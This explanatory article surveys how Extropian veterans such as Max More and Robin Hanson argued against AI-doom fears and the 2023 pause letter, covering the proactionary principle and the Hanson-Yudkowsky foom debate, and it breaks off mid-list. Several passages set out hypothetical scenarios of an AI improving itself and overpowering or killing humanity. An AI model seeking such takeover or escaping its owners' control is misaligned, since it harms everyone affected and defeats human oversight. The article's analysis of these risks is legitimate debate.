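# Extropian veterans against AI doom and the calls for a pause, 2023 to 2026

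## The 2023 calls for a pause and the Extropians who opposed them

The Extropians were the first organised transhumanists, people who hoped to use technology to escape ageing, death and the limits of the human mind. From 1991 they argued on an email list, where superhuman artificial intelligence was a regular subject. Some of them now disagree about whether building such an AI would kill everyone on Earth. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote to the list as a young AI enthusiast, believes it would, at least with anything like today's methods. Max More, the philosopher who co-founded the movement, stresses what people stand to lose if nobody builds it, according to Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026), an account of an online debate between the two men and other veterans of the list.

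The quarrel became public in 2023. In March an open letter called on AI companies to pause training their largest systems for six months, and in May a one-sentence statement ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Max More, the economist Robin Hanson, and Natasha Vita-More, then executive director of the transhumanist association Humanity+, argued against both. The phrase "Extropian veterans" covers people who were active in the movement's institute or on its mailing list in the 1990s and early 2000s and who still write about AI. It includes Yudkowsky, so it does not imply that they agree.

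In this dispute, a superintelligence is an AI that outperforms the best humans at practically every intellectual task. Alignment is the match between what an AI system pursues and what its makers or users want. Foom is a nickname for a sudden rise in which one AI improves itself, uses the gain to improve itself further, and ends up more powerful than the rest of the world combined. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a loss from which humanity never recovers. AI doom is the scenario in which a superhuman AI kills everyone or permanently disempowers humanity, and "doomer" is the critics' word for anyone who thinks it likely. An argument against foom does not rule out every path to doom, because humans might lose control slowly, to many systems at once.

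### The pause letter

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that has campaigned on large-scale technological risks since 2014, organised the letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated 22 March. Its signatories called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, immediately and for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include every key actor. If the labs could not arrange one quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium.

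The signatories complained mainly that labs were racing to build systems that not even their creators could "understand, predict, or reliably control", and that nobody was planning for the consequences with enough care. They asked whether machines should flood the world with propaganda, whether people should automate away all jobs, including the fulfilling ones, and whether anyone should build nonhuman minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". They wrote that unelected technology executives should not make such decisions. OpenAI had recently written that at some point it might be important to get independent review before training new systems, and to limit the growth of the computing power used to create them. The signatories argued that this point had arrived.

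The request rested on the rule that developers should build powerful systems only once there is good reason to think that the effects will be positive and the risks manageable. Systems with larger possible effects require stronger reasons. This puts the burden of proof on developers. Max More had spent years defending the opposite presumption. His proactionary principle starts from the freedom to innovate and counts the harms of restricting a technology as well as those of the technology itself.

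The proposed pause was narrower than much of the later argument about it suggests, and AI research in general could continue. Labs and independent experts would spend the six months writing shared safety protocols, audited by outsiders, that would make any system following them "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The signatories also wanted new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, watermarks on synthetic content, public money for safety research and legal liability for harm caused by AI. Some opponents of a pause would soon offer liability as the alternative.

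The Future of Life Institute gave more detail a few days later in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause on Giant AI* (2023). The institute's staff had written the letter in consultation with AI experts, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and the heads of several AI-focused organisations; everyone else first saw it when asked to sign. To define "more powerful than GPT-4", the institute suggested using the total computation in a training run as a proxy and applying the pause above a set threshold. It thought six months was too short for rival countries to catch up. It also conceded that the governance measures would take longer than six months, and presented the pause as a way to gather political will for them. It cited as a precedent the 1975 Asilomar conference, where scientists who had halted some experiments with recombinant DNA agreed on rules for resuming the work.

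Kahn (2023) reported on 29 March, in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*, that more than 1,100 people had already signed the letter. The count reached 27,565 by early May and stands at 31,810 on the Future of Life Institute's page for the letter. Besides Musk and Wozniak, the names included Bengio and Russell, the neural-network pioneer John Hopfield, the economist Daron Acemoglu and the historian Yuval Noah Harari. Early on, pranksters added a few people who had never signed, because the text leaked before the institute had checks in place.

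No pause followed. Six months after the letter, the physicist Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the institute, told The Guardian (2023) that he had not expected it to stop companies from working towards models more powerful than GPT-4. He blamed a "race to the bottom" that locked executives in.

### Yudkowsky's essay and the extinction statement

Yudkowsky thought the letter asked for far too little. His essay in *Time* magazine that month, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (Yudkowsky, 2023), called for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs. Researchers had taken more than sixty years to get from the first idea of artificial intelligence to the systems of 2023, and he thought that making a superhuman AI safe, in the minimal sense of not killing literally everyone, could easily take half as long. He also argued that researchers could not work by trial and error, as they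 do in other fields, because if the first superhuman AI went wrong, nobody would survive to learn from the mistake.

He concluded that governments should shut down the large clusters of specialised chips on which companies train AI, track every such chip sold, and cap the computing power allowed in any training run, lowering the cap as training methods became more efficient. Militaries would not be exempt. If a country outside the agreement built a cluster, the others should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He added that nuclear-armed allies should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange if that was necessary to prevent large training runs.

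Even among people who shared Yudkowsky's worry, the airstrike sentence drew most of the criticism. On the Effective Altruism Forum, where a member had posted long extracts from his essay, one commenter objected that bombing countries that had never signed a treaty goes well beyond enforcing it. Another replied that a state that stayed outside the Biological Weapons Convention and then flagrantly ignored it might also face force, after diplomacy and sanctions. A third recalled that Israel had bombed an unfinished Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a suspected nuclear site in Syria in 2007 without starting a war, though neither country had nuclear weapons to retaliate with. The most useful comment was that a policy that makes sense to someone who puts the chance of doom above 99 per cent looks insane to someone who puts it below 20. In much of their 2023 writing, the Extropian veterans attacked the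 higher estimate.

The extinction statement was much milder. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) announced on 30 May that leading researchers and executives had signed a single sentence saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority", on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton and Bengio signed, as did the heads of the three leading American and British labs: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. No leader from Meta signed.

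The sentence did not call for a pause or any other policy, which is a large part of why it attracted people who had stayed away in March. Meyer (2023), in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers*, recalled Altman's complaint that the pause letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed. Musk and Wozniak did not sign this time. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, defended the statement's brevity, arguing that a longer text loses its message and gives people small details to object to. Meyer thought that talk of extinction made the technology look impressive while leaving the companies free to do as they liked, and he feared a moral panic. The linguist Emily Bender, whose work the pause letter had cited as evidence of risk, objected that the harm to worry about was what corporations were already doing in the name of AI.

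The calls of 2023 made quite different demands, so a reply to one may not answer the others. Someone can think a six-month pause useless and airstrikes on data centres mad, and still sign the May statement. The demands have since moved somewhat closer to Yudkowsky's. In September 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and strong public support for it. The call has about 134,000 signatures, more than four times as many as the pause letter.

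### The Extropy Institute, its list and Humanity+

The movement began as a magazine, *Extropy*. More and his friend Tom Bell, who wrote as T. O. Morrow, printed fifty copies of the first issue in 1988, according to *The Extropian Creed* (Goertzel, 2000). Goertzel, an AI researcher, knew several members and had mixed feelings about the movement. More and Bell founded the Extropy Institute in 1990. The email list followed in 1991 and the first conference in 1994.

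Bell had coined "extropy" as a counterpart to entropy. In the Extropy Institute's *Principles of Extropy*, More defined it as the extent of a system's "intelligence, functional order, vitality, and capacity and drive for improvement", and he insisted that the principles prescribed no particular beliefs, technologies or policies. But Goertzel found that the great majority of members were radical libertarians who wanted little or no government, and he thought the combination of this politics with technological optimism was what set Extropians apart.

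Not all Extropians were optimistic about the future of the human race. Goertzel quotes the roboticist Hans Moravec, a hero of the movement, who told an interviewer in 1993 that the social effects of advanced robots were largely irrelevant because people would be left behind "like the second stage of a rocket". More's picture of the future was much kinder. Still, Extropians were discussing the replacement of humanity by machines thirty years before the pause letter, and some did not regard it as a disaster.

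The list was small, but its members became unusually prominent. *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list* names Hanson and Yudkowsky among the notable members, along with the inventor Ray Kurzweil, the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The case for a pause owes as much to the list as the case against it, since Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* appears in the first footnote of the pause letter.

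The Extropy Institute closed in 2006. Humanity+ gives the year as 2004, but the institute sent its closing announcement to its own list in May 2006. In that announcement, *Next Steps*, Vita-More wrote as president that the board considered the institute's mission essentially complete and would now promote the proactionary principle. The principle had come out of an earlier fight over government restrictions on biotechnology. The institute held a "Vital Progress Summit" in 2004 in response to those restrictions, as Humanity+'s *Changes at Humanity Plus and Our Future Path* recounts. The pause letter's signatories cited human cloning and changes to the human germline as cases where society had sensibly stopped. People who had organised against limits on biotechnology were unlikely to find those examples reassuring.

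Humanity+, which began as the World Transhumanist Association, is a separate organisation that continued after the institute closed. It runs conferences and educational programmes on life extension, AI and human enhancement.

### The people

More studied philosophy, politics and economics at Oxford and took a doctorate in philosophy at the University of Southern California in 1995. From 2010 to 2020 he ran Alcor, a company that preserves the dead at low temperature in the hope that later medicine can revive them. He now writes and speaks as an independent philosopher. His wife, Vita-More, is an artist and designer by background. Her curriculum vitae, *Natasha Vita More*, lists her as president of the Extropy Institute from 2002 to 2005, though she signed the closing letter with that title a year later. She chaired Humanity+ from 2011 to 2018. She then held the association's top staff post,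 executive director, throughout the arguments of 2023 and until August 2024, when she became president emeritus.

Hanson is an economist at George Mason University in Virginia. The Observer's *The Tommorow People* (1995) placed him "chief among the thinkers" of the Extropian magazine, for his scheme to let people bet on scientific questions and his theories of what would follow if someone copied human minds into computers. He also posted regularly to the Extropian list. In *Re: Question from Wired magazine*, Hanson (1999) answered an editor who had asked why life extension, personal flying machines and head transplants had still not arrived. His later arguments about AI rest much more on economics than on Extropian beliefs.

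Yudkowsky took the strangest path from the same list. In September 1999, in *History of ExI and Foresight?*, Yudkowsky (1999) asked fellow members who had founded the Extropy Institute, where its money came from and how it found volunteers. The next year he had his own institute, the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), which then aimed to build superhuman AI. Goertzel describes the plan, which Yudkowsky called "seed AI", as writing a moderately intelligent program that can modify its own code and letting it make itself smarter and smarter. This is the mechanism of foom, and in 2000 Yudkowsky wanted to start it. He was also a libertarian who believed that governments fail worst at the leading edge of technology, but by 2023 he was asking them to shut down leading-edge AI development by force.

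Other transhumanists fit neither camp neatly. Anders Sandberg was as much a fixture of the old list as More. His profile at the Institute for Futures Studies in Stockholm, *Anders Sandberg*, lists human enhancement and brain emulation, both classic Extropian interests, alongside global catastrophic risks and AI safety. He was previously a senior research fellow at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. David Wood, who chairs the discussion group London Futurists, also looks forward to radical technology but argues for active oversight of advanced AI.

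## The proactionary principle, 2000 to 2013

Max More judges a pause on AI by the proactionary principle, a rule he wrote for technology in general. He developed it during two disputes, one over robots and nanotechnology in 2000 and one over biotechnology in 2004.

### Joy's call to relinquish and More's reply

In April 2000 Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, published the essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" in Wired. He feared genetic engineering, nanotechnology (building things molecule by molecule) and robotics, including intelligent machines, which he thought possible by 2030. Governments had developed nuclear weapons in their own laboratories, but companies were developing the new technologies for profit, and Joy thought that knowledge alone might soon be enough to cause mass destruction. He worried most that the products might copy themselves. His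 most vivid example was "gray goo", microscopic machines that multiply until they have consumed the living world. He wrote that a simple laboratory accident could start it and that humanity could not risk such accidents.

Joy proposed what he called relinquishment, meaning that people should stop developing the most dangerous technologies and limit their pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. He rejected two alternatives. People could leave Earth, but their troubles would probably follow them. They could build defences, such as the nanotechnological immune system for the biosphere that Eric Drexler had proposed, but such a system might malfunction and attack the biosphere. Joy's precedent for relinquishment was the United States' unilateral decision to give up biological weapons. These weapons are hard to invent but easy to copy, so by developing them the United States would have created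 a threat to itself. Joy admitted that checking compliance would require inspections on an unprecedented scale, which would greatly weaken privacy and the protection of trade secrets.

More answered on 7 May with *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (More, 2000), published on the Extropy Institute's website. He accused Joy of ignoring people who had studied these dangers for years. He also called relinquishment unrealistic, arguing that no ban could be universal, so scrupulous researchers would stop and the least scrupulous would carry on.

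The history of biological weapons partly supports both men. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention against them and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history, as More's argument would predict. But most countries did not pursue these weapons, and a ban that a few countries break may still be safer than a race among dozens. The strength of More's objection depends on how much damage one cheat can do and how easily others can catch it.

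### From the reply to a written principle

In October 2003, *Beyond Therapy* (President's Council on Bioethics, 2003) raised doubts about using medicine to improve healthy people. The Extropy Institute (2004) responded with the Vital Progress Summit, an online debate chaired by Vita-More that ran from 15 to 29 February 2004. Ray Kurzweil's keynote, *Statement for Extropy Institute Vital Progress Summit* (2004), called technology a double-edged sword. The organisers had decided what to oppose, and chosen most of the proactionary principle's name, before the debate began. The Extropy Institute's *Artists for Smart Biotechnology! Press Release* (2004), issued the day before the summit opened, promised a "ProActionary Statement" against both the council's report and the precautionary principle.

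More wrote the text with suggestions from participants. It was public by May 2004, when the longevity website Fight Aging! quoted it in *The Proactionary Principle* (2004). The first draft, version 1.0 of More's *The Proactionary Principle*, had seven rules. Version 1.2, *The Proactionary Principle* (More, 2005), is dated 29 July 2005 and has ten, although More mentions nine in the introduction. That November, he sent an "almost final" text, also called *The Proactionary Principle* (More, 2005), to the Extropian list for comment and mentioned that he was halfway through a book on the subject. He revised the ten rules again in March 2008, in *The Proactionary Principle* (More, 2008). The 2013 version has five rules and is a chapter in *The Transhumanist Reader* (More and Vita-More, 2013), an anthology he edited with his wife.

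### The rules

The shortest form of the principle is the slogan "Progress should not bow to fear, but should proceed with eyes wide open." Its operative part is the presumption that, because freedom to innovate is valuable to humanity, anyone who wants to restrict a technology has to make the case for doing so. This presumption was the first rule in every version up to 2008, and in 2013 More moved it into a preamble that governs the other five rules.

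Under the rule "Be Objective and Comprehensive," More wants officials to follow an explicit procedure and use forecasting methods that have a good record, such as reference-class forecasting, which estimates a new case from the results of similar past cases. He says officials should compare every reasonable option, including doing nothing, and count the benefits they would lose by abandoning the technology. They should also look for effects that are delayed or spread thinly over many people. More adds that greater uncertainty weakens the justification for major policy changes, whereas supporters of precaution tend to draw the opposite conclusion.

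Under "Prioritize Natural and Human Risks", More gives a death from an infection the same weight as a death from a vaccine. Because money spent on one danger is not available for another, he ranks dangers, putting immediate threats before remote ones, proven threats before hypothetical ones, and lasting or irreversible damage before temporary damage.

Under "Embrace Diverse Input", officials should hear the people affected and, wherever feasible, let them make their own trade-offs with the help of information and warnings. More thinks prohibition rarely works, and that when it does, it destroys the benefits too.

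The rule that matters most for a pause is "Make Response and Restitution Proportionate". Under it, officials may consider restrictions only if the possible harm has "both significant probability and severity". They should discount any harm that people could adapt to, and make any restriction as narrow as possible while still effective. Whoever causes harm should pay for it quickly.

Finally, "Revisit and Revise" means writing down forecasts, comparing them with what happened, and monitoring a product after its release. In the 2005 texts, More asked for a trigger that would prompt officials to revisit a decision once conditions might have changed. In the 2008 text, he added that the review must come soon enough for "effective and affordable corrective action".

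### Weak and strong precaution

More wrote all this to replace the precautionary principle, which is a family of rules. Governments adopted a weak form in the Rio Declaration of 1992. They agreed that where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. This excludes one bad reason for delay but settles little else. The strong form comes from the Wingspread Statement of 1998 (More's texts date it to 1999 and to 1988). It calls for precautionary measures against any threat of harm to health or the environment, even before scientists have fully established cause and effect, and puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to go ahead.

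More drew this distinction himself in 2004 and then condemned every version of the precautionary principle. His main complaint is that precautionary regulators imagine the worst a technology could do and assume that blocking it will do no harm. In 2013 he argued that applying the principle literally would have stopped aeroplanes, aspirin, chlorine and penicillin, which is toxic to guinea pigs. He also argued that the principle forbids its own use, because precaution can do harm.

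The legal scholar Cass Sunstein makes the same point more carefully in *Precautions & nature* and calls the strongest forms of the precautionary principle incoherent. In one of his examples, strict testing of medicines protects patients from bad drugs but also keeps good drugs from them for years. A rule against creating any risk would therefore forbid both strict and lax testing. The economist Bryan Caplan endorsed More's essay in a 2007 post for Econlib and said its best rules were those on proven threats and on equal treatment of natural risks.

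More is right about the strong form of the precautionary principle, but it is less clear that anyone governs by it. In *Knowing and acting*, the fullest published criticism of his proactionary principle, Holbrook and Briggle (2013) accuse him of attacking a caricature. The European Commission's guidance of 2000 requires precautionary measures to be proportionate and consistent, to take account of costs and benefits, and to change as the science develops, which is close to More's own list. Myers (2002), a supporter of precaution, describes its simplest use in *Questions For Precautionary Thinking* as a kind of emergency measure to slow down a new technology. One extreme wording that More quotes in 2013 as a well-known version comes from the bioethicists Søren Holm and John Harris, who were attacking the principle at the time.

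Holbrook and Briggle place the precautionary and proactionary principles on a single scale of how much people should know before they act. They also suspect that people often choose a principle to suit a conclusion they have already reached. The Sierra Club, an American environmental group, is precautionary about drilling for shale gas and proactionary about wind and solar power. Still, the principles conflict when evidence is lacking. If nobody knows whether a product is dangerous, a precautionary official keeps it off the market and a proactionary one allows its sale.

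### A new drug under the rules

More mentions in passing a drug that causes birth defects but could greatly help people who are not pregnant. An example with invented numbers shows how his rules would handle such a drug. Suppose a disease kills 2,000 people a year and a new drug would save half of them. Animal tests suggest that the drug may harm a fetus, and a regulator proposes a two-year ban while researchers investigate.

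The regulator has to justify the ban, and More's rule on comprehensiveness requires it to count the deaths the ban would cause. Two years without the drug would lead to 2,000 deaths, and under the rule on natural risks these count as much as deaths from a side effect. Suppose also that 300 pregnant women a year would take the drug if anyone could buy it, and that there is a one-in-three chance that it damages every exposed fetus. The expected number of damaged children is then 100 a year. This harm is likely and severe enough to justify a restriction. The narrowest restriction that works is to keep the drug from patients who are or may become pregnant, and to let everyone else decide whether to take it, with a clear warning. The manufacturer would compensate anyone the drug harmed, and the regulator would record the outcomes and set a date for review. Under the Wingspread rule, the drug would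 stay off the market until its maker had shown it to be safe.

More's answer looks better here, and it resembles the way doctors now use thalidomide. But a narrow restriction like his requires knowing which patients to exclude, and at first nobody knew that about thalidomide. Companies sold it as a sedative from 1957, and it caused severe defects in about 10,000 children before they withdrew it. The United States escaped most of the damage because Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration, refused to approve the drug without better evidence of safety, which put the burden of proof on the company. Decades later, regulators allowed the drug again for a complication of leprosy and for a blood cancer, with strict controls on pregnancy. They could restrict it narrowly by then because doctors had learned from the disaster who was at risk.

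### Learning by trial and error

Some defenders of the principle accept that people will learn in this way and think there is often no other way. Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of Wired, makes this argument in *The Pro-Actionary Principle*, on his blog The Technium. The first motorists worried about exploding engines and failing brakes. The larger harms, such as pollution and long commutes, appeared only once millions of people were driving, and no laboratory test of a single car could have revealed them. Kelly concludes that people should try a new technology at once, monitor it for as long as it exists, compensate its victims quickly, and find a better use for it if it does more harm than good. For example, he would stop spraying DDT on crops and use it to fight malaria in homes. Kelly cut More's ten rules to five, which he called "Pro-Actions". More's 2013 chapter also has five rules under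 that label, but Kelly's list is probably older, because he mentions only the drafts of 2004 and 2005.

The sociologist Steve Fuller and his co-author Veronika Lipinska gave "proactionary" a different meaning in their book *The Proactionary Imperative*. More uses the term for a way of making decisions, with a presumption against government restrictions. In the Breakthrough Institute's *The Rise of the Up-Wingers Part Two*, Fuller defines it as embracing risk as an opportunity, and he wants the state to encourage this. Fuller's *Towards a Proactionary Welfare State* (2014) argues that governments should promote risk-taking on a scale comparable to that of earlier generations, whose experiments were often violent, but with better monitoring and with compensation for the people harmed. He would measure progress by how freely and knowingly people accept greater risks, and he asks them to treat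 even their own lives as negotiable. David and Meredith's review of *The Proactionary Imperative* summarises its programme as a shift in emphasis from protection to opportunity, in which citizens have a "right" to liberate science.

More's rules contain no such demand and leave people free to be cautious on their own account, so an objection to Fuller's programme is not necessarily an objection to More's. But Fuller describes well what both versions need. He pictures humanity as a seasoned gambler who keeps raising the stakes but "loses affordably" and learns from each loss. A gambler who stakes everything and loses cannot bet again, and so cannot use what the loss taught him.

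### When one error is final

More's rules are unclear about a technology with a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing all eight billion people on Earth. Its expected death toll is eight million, not counting anyone who would have been born later.

On one reading, the proportionality rule excludes any restriction, because the harm must have significant probability as well as severity, and one in a thousand may not count as significant. More gives no threshold. But his first draft also asked for measures proportionate to the "probability and magnitude" of the impact. That means multiplying the two, and eight million expected deaths would justify heavy restrictions. The two tests usually agree for ordinary products, but they give different answers when a harm is very unlikely and unlimited in size.

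More's ranking of risks does not settle how to treat human extinction through a new technology. Such a risk ranks near the bottom for being remote, hypothetical and uncertain but at the top for being irreversible, and More does not explain how to weigh these criteria against each other. His discount for harms that people can adapt to does not apply, because nobody can adapt to extinction. He also warns that claims of irreversible harm may be false and that some irreversible changes hardly matter, which is fair in many environmental disputes but not relevant to extinction.

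In one paragraph of his chapter for the *Reader*, More names superintelligent AI, runaway nanomachines and engineered viruses as possible causes of extinction. He writes that people should discuss them without becoming obsessive, because stopping progress is also risky. If some group is going to develop a superbug, he argues, everyone else had better develop faster ways to identify and defeat it. This works best when the defence differs from the threat, as a vaccine differs from a virus, and less well when people would have to build the dangerous thing to defend against it, which was Joy's objection to shields in 2000.

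Restitution also fails. In a footnote, Joy cites David Forrest, a writer on nanotechnology regulation, who pointed out that no developer could cover the cost of destroying the biosphere, so strict liability would in theory forbid the work altogether. In practice, no court would survive such a disaster to award damages.

Trial and error can still work if the danger appears on a small scale first. More prefers limited experiments to universal bans, and a limited experiment that fails in a limited way can teach people a lot. Kelly's argument about cars makes this approach less reliable, because if a technology's worst effects appear only when it is almost everywhere, early trials may go well and mislead people. Whether a particular technology gives early warnings is a question of fact that general principles cannot settle.

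Other writers have proposed rules for harms that may be severe or irreversible. The futurist Jamais Cascio was unhappy with both the precautionary and the proactionary principles. A blog post, *Cascio's Reversibility Principle* (2006), quotes his alternative, which is to prefer decisions that people can later undo when a useful technology might do serious harm, and to count the benefits lost by holding back. Sunstein (2006), in *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, likens caution to buying an option, because a regulator who does not yet know how likely or how large an irreversible harm is gives something up now to keep the power to prevent it later. Sunstein adds a separate principle for catastrophes, which supports special precautions against the worst case. The philosopher Rupert Read goes further in *How to think responsibly about the climate crisis, via precautionary reasoning*, arguing that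 precaution escapes the usual criticisms when a threat has no limit to how bad it could be, and that people should not regard it as a second-best substitute for scientific confidence.

Delaying a technology to research its dangers is better than going ahead if d × p × V is greater than c. Here p is the probability that the technology is fatal, V is the value of everything that would be lost if it were, d is the chance that the research would reveal a fatal flaw in time to stop, and c is the value of what is lost by waiting, including the lives the technology would have saved in the meantime. The formula assumes that the research raises no false alarms. If p is one in a hundred and d is one in two, a delay is justified when c is less than half a per cent of V. If the research would reveal nothing, d is zero and the delay is a pure loss, however large the risk.

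More could accept this calculation, since it counts the harm done by restriction, as he demands. It also answers one worry about precaution, that any imaginable catastrophe could justify stopping anything, because a delay must be likely to teach people something and must do less harm than the risk it removes would. But the calculation gives innovators no special protection. When p and d are unknown, More would require supporters of a delay to show that these values are large enough, while Joy would require developers to show that they are small.

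### Whether the principle allows a pause

More's text does not rule out a pause on AI. The pause letter's proposal was narrow, as he requires, and its six-month limit could have served as the trigger for review that his rules call for. His rules also require a restriction to be in proportion to the probable harm, so they would permit even the much harsher shutdown that Yudkowsky wanted if extinction were nearly certain, as Yudkowsky believes.

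An opponent of the letter could also find many arguments in More's rules. They would have put the burden of proof on the signatories, who would have had to estimate what would be lost in a six-month delay, show that rivals would not simply carry on, and explain what the labs would learn in the meantime. Above all, the signatories would have had to show, on evidence that More would accept, that a kind of machine nobody had yet built carried a significant probability of catastrophe.

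## Hanson's case against a sudden AI takeover, 2008 to April 2023

Robin Hanson has estimated the probability relevant to More's rules. In 2023 he put the chance that one AI suddenly improves itself, takes over the world and kills everyone at much less than one per cent. He expects AI to speed up economic growth more than industry did, but he thinks the gains will appear in many competing organisations at about the same time, so that none can overpower the rest.

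### The 2008 debate

Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about foom in late 2008 on Overcoming Bias, the blog they then shared. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) is a book of those posts.

Hanson opened with an imaginary company, UberTool, whose tools are unusually good at improving one another. It keeps the improvements to itself until it is productive enough to enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance. The nearest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, whose team demonstrated the computer mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. Engelbart saw early that computers could help people build better computer tools and led a skilled team that worked on the idea for years, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson's explanation was that good tools need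 thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users.

Yudkowsky thought an AI would differ crucially from Engelbart's team because it could improve the intelligence doing the improving, whereas the team had better software but the same brains as before. He expected such a system either to stall, because it was too weak to improve itself much, or to take off. As a precedent he cited the first self-replicating molecule, since nobody who had watched the universe until then could have extrapolated from past trends to butterflies.

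Hanson and Yudkowsky both thought that machine intelligence was more likely than not within a century and that its risks were almost unprecedented, and both wanted some people to work on making it friendly. They disagreed most about the chance that a single hand-coded AI would go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful without warning. Hanson put it below 1 per cent and believed Yudkowsky put it above 10.

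They also disagreed about what counts as evidence. Hanson relied on concepts that economists had tested on many past innovations. Yudkowsky objected that AI would change the causes behind past trends. Moore's law, the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip, depended on engineers who thought at human speed. He saw no reason for the old pace to continue if the engineers thought a million times faster.

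### "AI Risk, Again"

On 3 March 2023, when many people were alarmed by ChatGPT, Hanson restated his position in a blog post called "AI Risk, Again". He began by predicting that, if past trends continue, the world economy will enter a transition sometime in the next few centuries that lasts roughly a decade. After that, the economy may double every few months or faster, compared with about every fifteen years now.

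An economy that doubles every three months is doubling sixty times as fast as today's, which takes fifteen years. Its four doublings a year multiply output by sixteen, while today's economy grows by a little under 5 per cent a year.

Hanson had brought this forecast to the Extropians a quarter of a century earlier. In June 1998 Hanson (1998), in *Long-Run Growth Trends*, told the mailing list that within about fifty years the economy might move to a doubling time of between one month and four years. The work behind the message was a paper in which Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, fitted curves to estimates of world output over two million years. He found that a few long periods of steady exponential growth, which he called modes, described the estimates well. His preferred version has three:

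| Growth mode | Doubling time | Speed-up over the previous mode |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | – |
| Farming | 909 years | about 250 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | about 140 times |

The real economy doubles more slowly than every 6.3 years because, in this version, the change from farming to industry is still under way. If the next mode speeds up growth by a similar factor, the economy will double about every two weeks. Hanson's 2023 figure of a "few months" is at the cautious end of his range.

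He thinks AI is the most likely cause of the next transition, perhaps in the form of ems, which are software emulations of particular human brains. He notes that a fully automated factory could already double in a few months, and that algorithms have improved about as fast as hardware.

Yudkowsky could agree with most of this, but he and Hanson disagree about what happens during the transition. Hanson argues that growth has been steady because almost every innovation, and every venture that produces one, is tiny compared with the world economy. He grants that the human, farming and industrial revolutions may each have come from a single underlying innovation. But those were the three biggest innovations in history, and each time large parts of the world took off together, rather than one tiny part suddenly exterminating the rest. He adds that a decade gives companies plenty of time to notice,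 through ordinary testing, that their AI systems no longer do what their owners want.

Hanson's account of the past somewhat understates how one-sided it was. Modern humans began as a small population in Africa, and every other human species is now extinct. In the 2008 debate he had accepted that some early innovations, above all the origin of life, left one winner and no surviving rivals. He thought farming and industry had been less one-sided because information had begun to leak more easily between competitors, and he expected the leaks to continue.

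### Whether AI progress comes in lumps

Hanson calls the underlying issue "lumpiness", meaning how much of a field's progress comes from a few large advances. A team may leave every rival behind if it makes a discovery that holds most of the value, but no team gets far ahead for long when the value is spread across thousands of small improvements. In *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* (Hanson, 2022), he argues that progress is smoother in wider fields, because jumps in the many narrow fields within them average out. Foom would require a breakthrough in mental work as a whole, which is a wider category than energy or transport.

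In a 2023 interview with the political writer Richard Hanania, *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live*, Hanson gave an economist's reason for doubting such a breakthrough. He argued that investors and engineers already put their effort wherever improvement is easiest, including into code that helps to write code, and that the growth we see is the result. Anyone who predicts a sudden explosion therefore has to explain what much easier method everybody else has missed. Hanson also pointed out that corporations are already a kind of superintelligence and improve themselves without taking over the world. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, a reply posted on the forum LessWrong, concedes that large organisations are somewhat superintelligent but predicts that AIs will become far more intelligent than any of them.

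In his book *The Age of Em* (2016), Hanson had listed evidence from AI research, in a passage that Luke Muehlhauser reproduces on his website. He argued that over sixty years, the high-level design of AI systems had made only a modest difference to how well they worked, and that proposals for new designs were becoming rare. These claims have held up poorly, since a year later researchers at Google published the transformer, the design behind today's large language models. But Google's competitors were soon using the published design, which is the kind of leak that Hanson expects.

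Yudkowsky's favourite counterexample was AlphaGo Zero, a Google DeepMind program that taught itself the board game Go in 2017 without studying any human games and soon surpassed all earlier programs. He argued that it threw away everything people had learned about Go and got what looked like foom even without improving its own code. *How Deviant Recent AI Progress Lumpiness* (Hanson, 2018) answered that one big earthquake should not much change anyone's estimate of how often big earthquakes happen, though two in a row would be stronger evidence. Hanson also proposed a test based on citations. If recent machine-learning research were unusually lumpy, a few papers should collect an unusually large share of the citations, and he expected that they did not.

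Hanson noted a weakness in this test a few days later. Citations might depend on a discovery's rank within its field rather than its size, in which case every field would show the same pattern. A commenter raised a deeper problem, using the first nuclear bomb as an example. Its makers needed many small improvements, none of which produced a nuclear explosion alone, but together they took the yield from zero to 22 kilotons. Small innovations can therefore add up to a sudden change in what a machine can do. For a takeover, though, one team would also have to cross such a threshold well before everyone else.

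AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI might develop, also looked into sudden jumps. Its *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* reports no convincing reason to think a large jump is more likely in AI than in technology generally, where such jumps are very rare, although the group considers the question open. The history of technology tends to support Hanson's claim, but AI could still turn out to have a threshold at which progress jumps.

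### What foom would require

Three weeks after the pause letter, on 14 April 2023, Hanson made his case to a wider audience in Quillette's *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (2023). He left foom until last, as the most overwrought of the fears he discussed, though it was the main one among people who had answered his recent poll on Twitter. Between this essay and "AI Risk, Again", he names the following assumptions:

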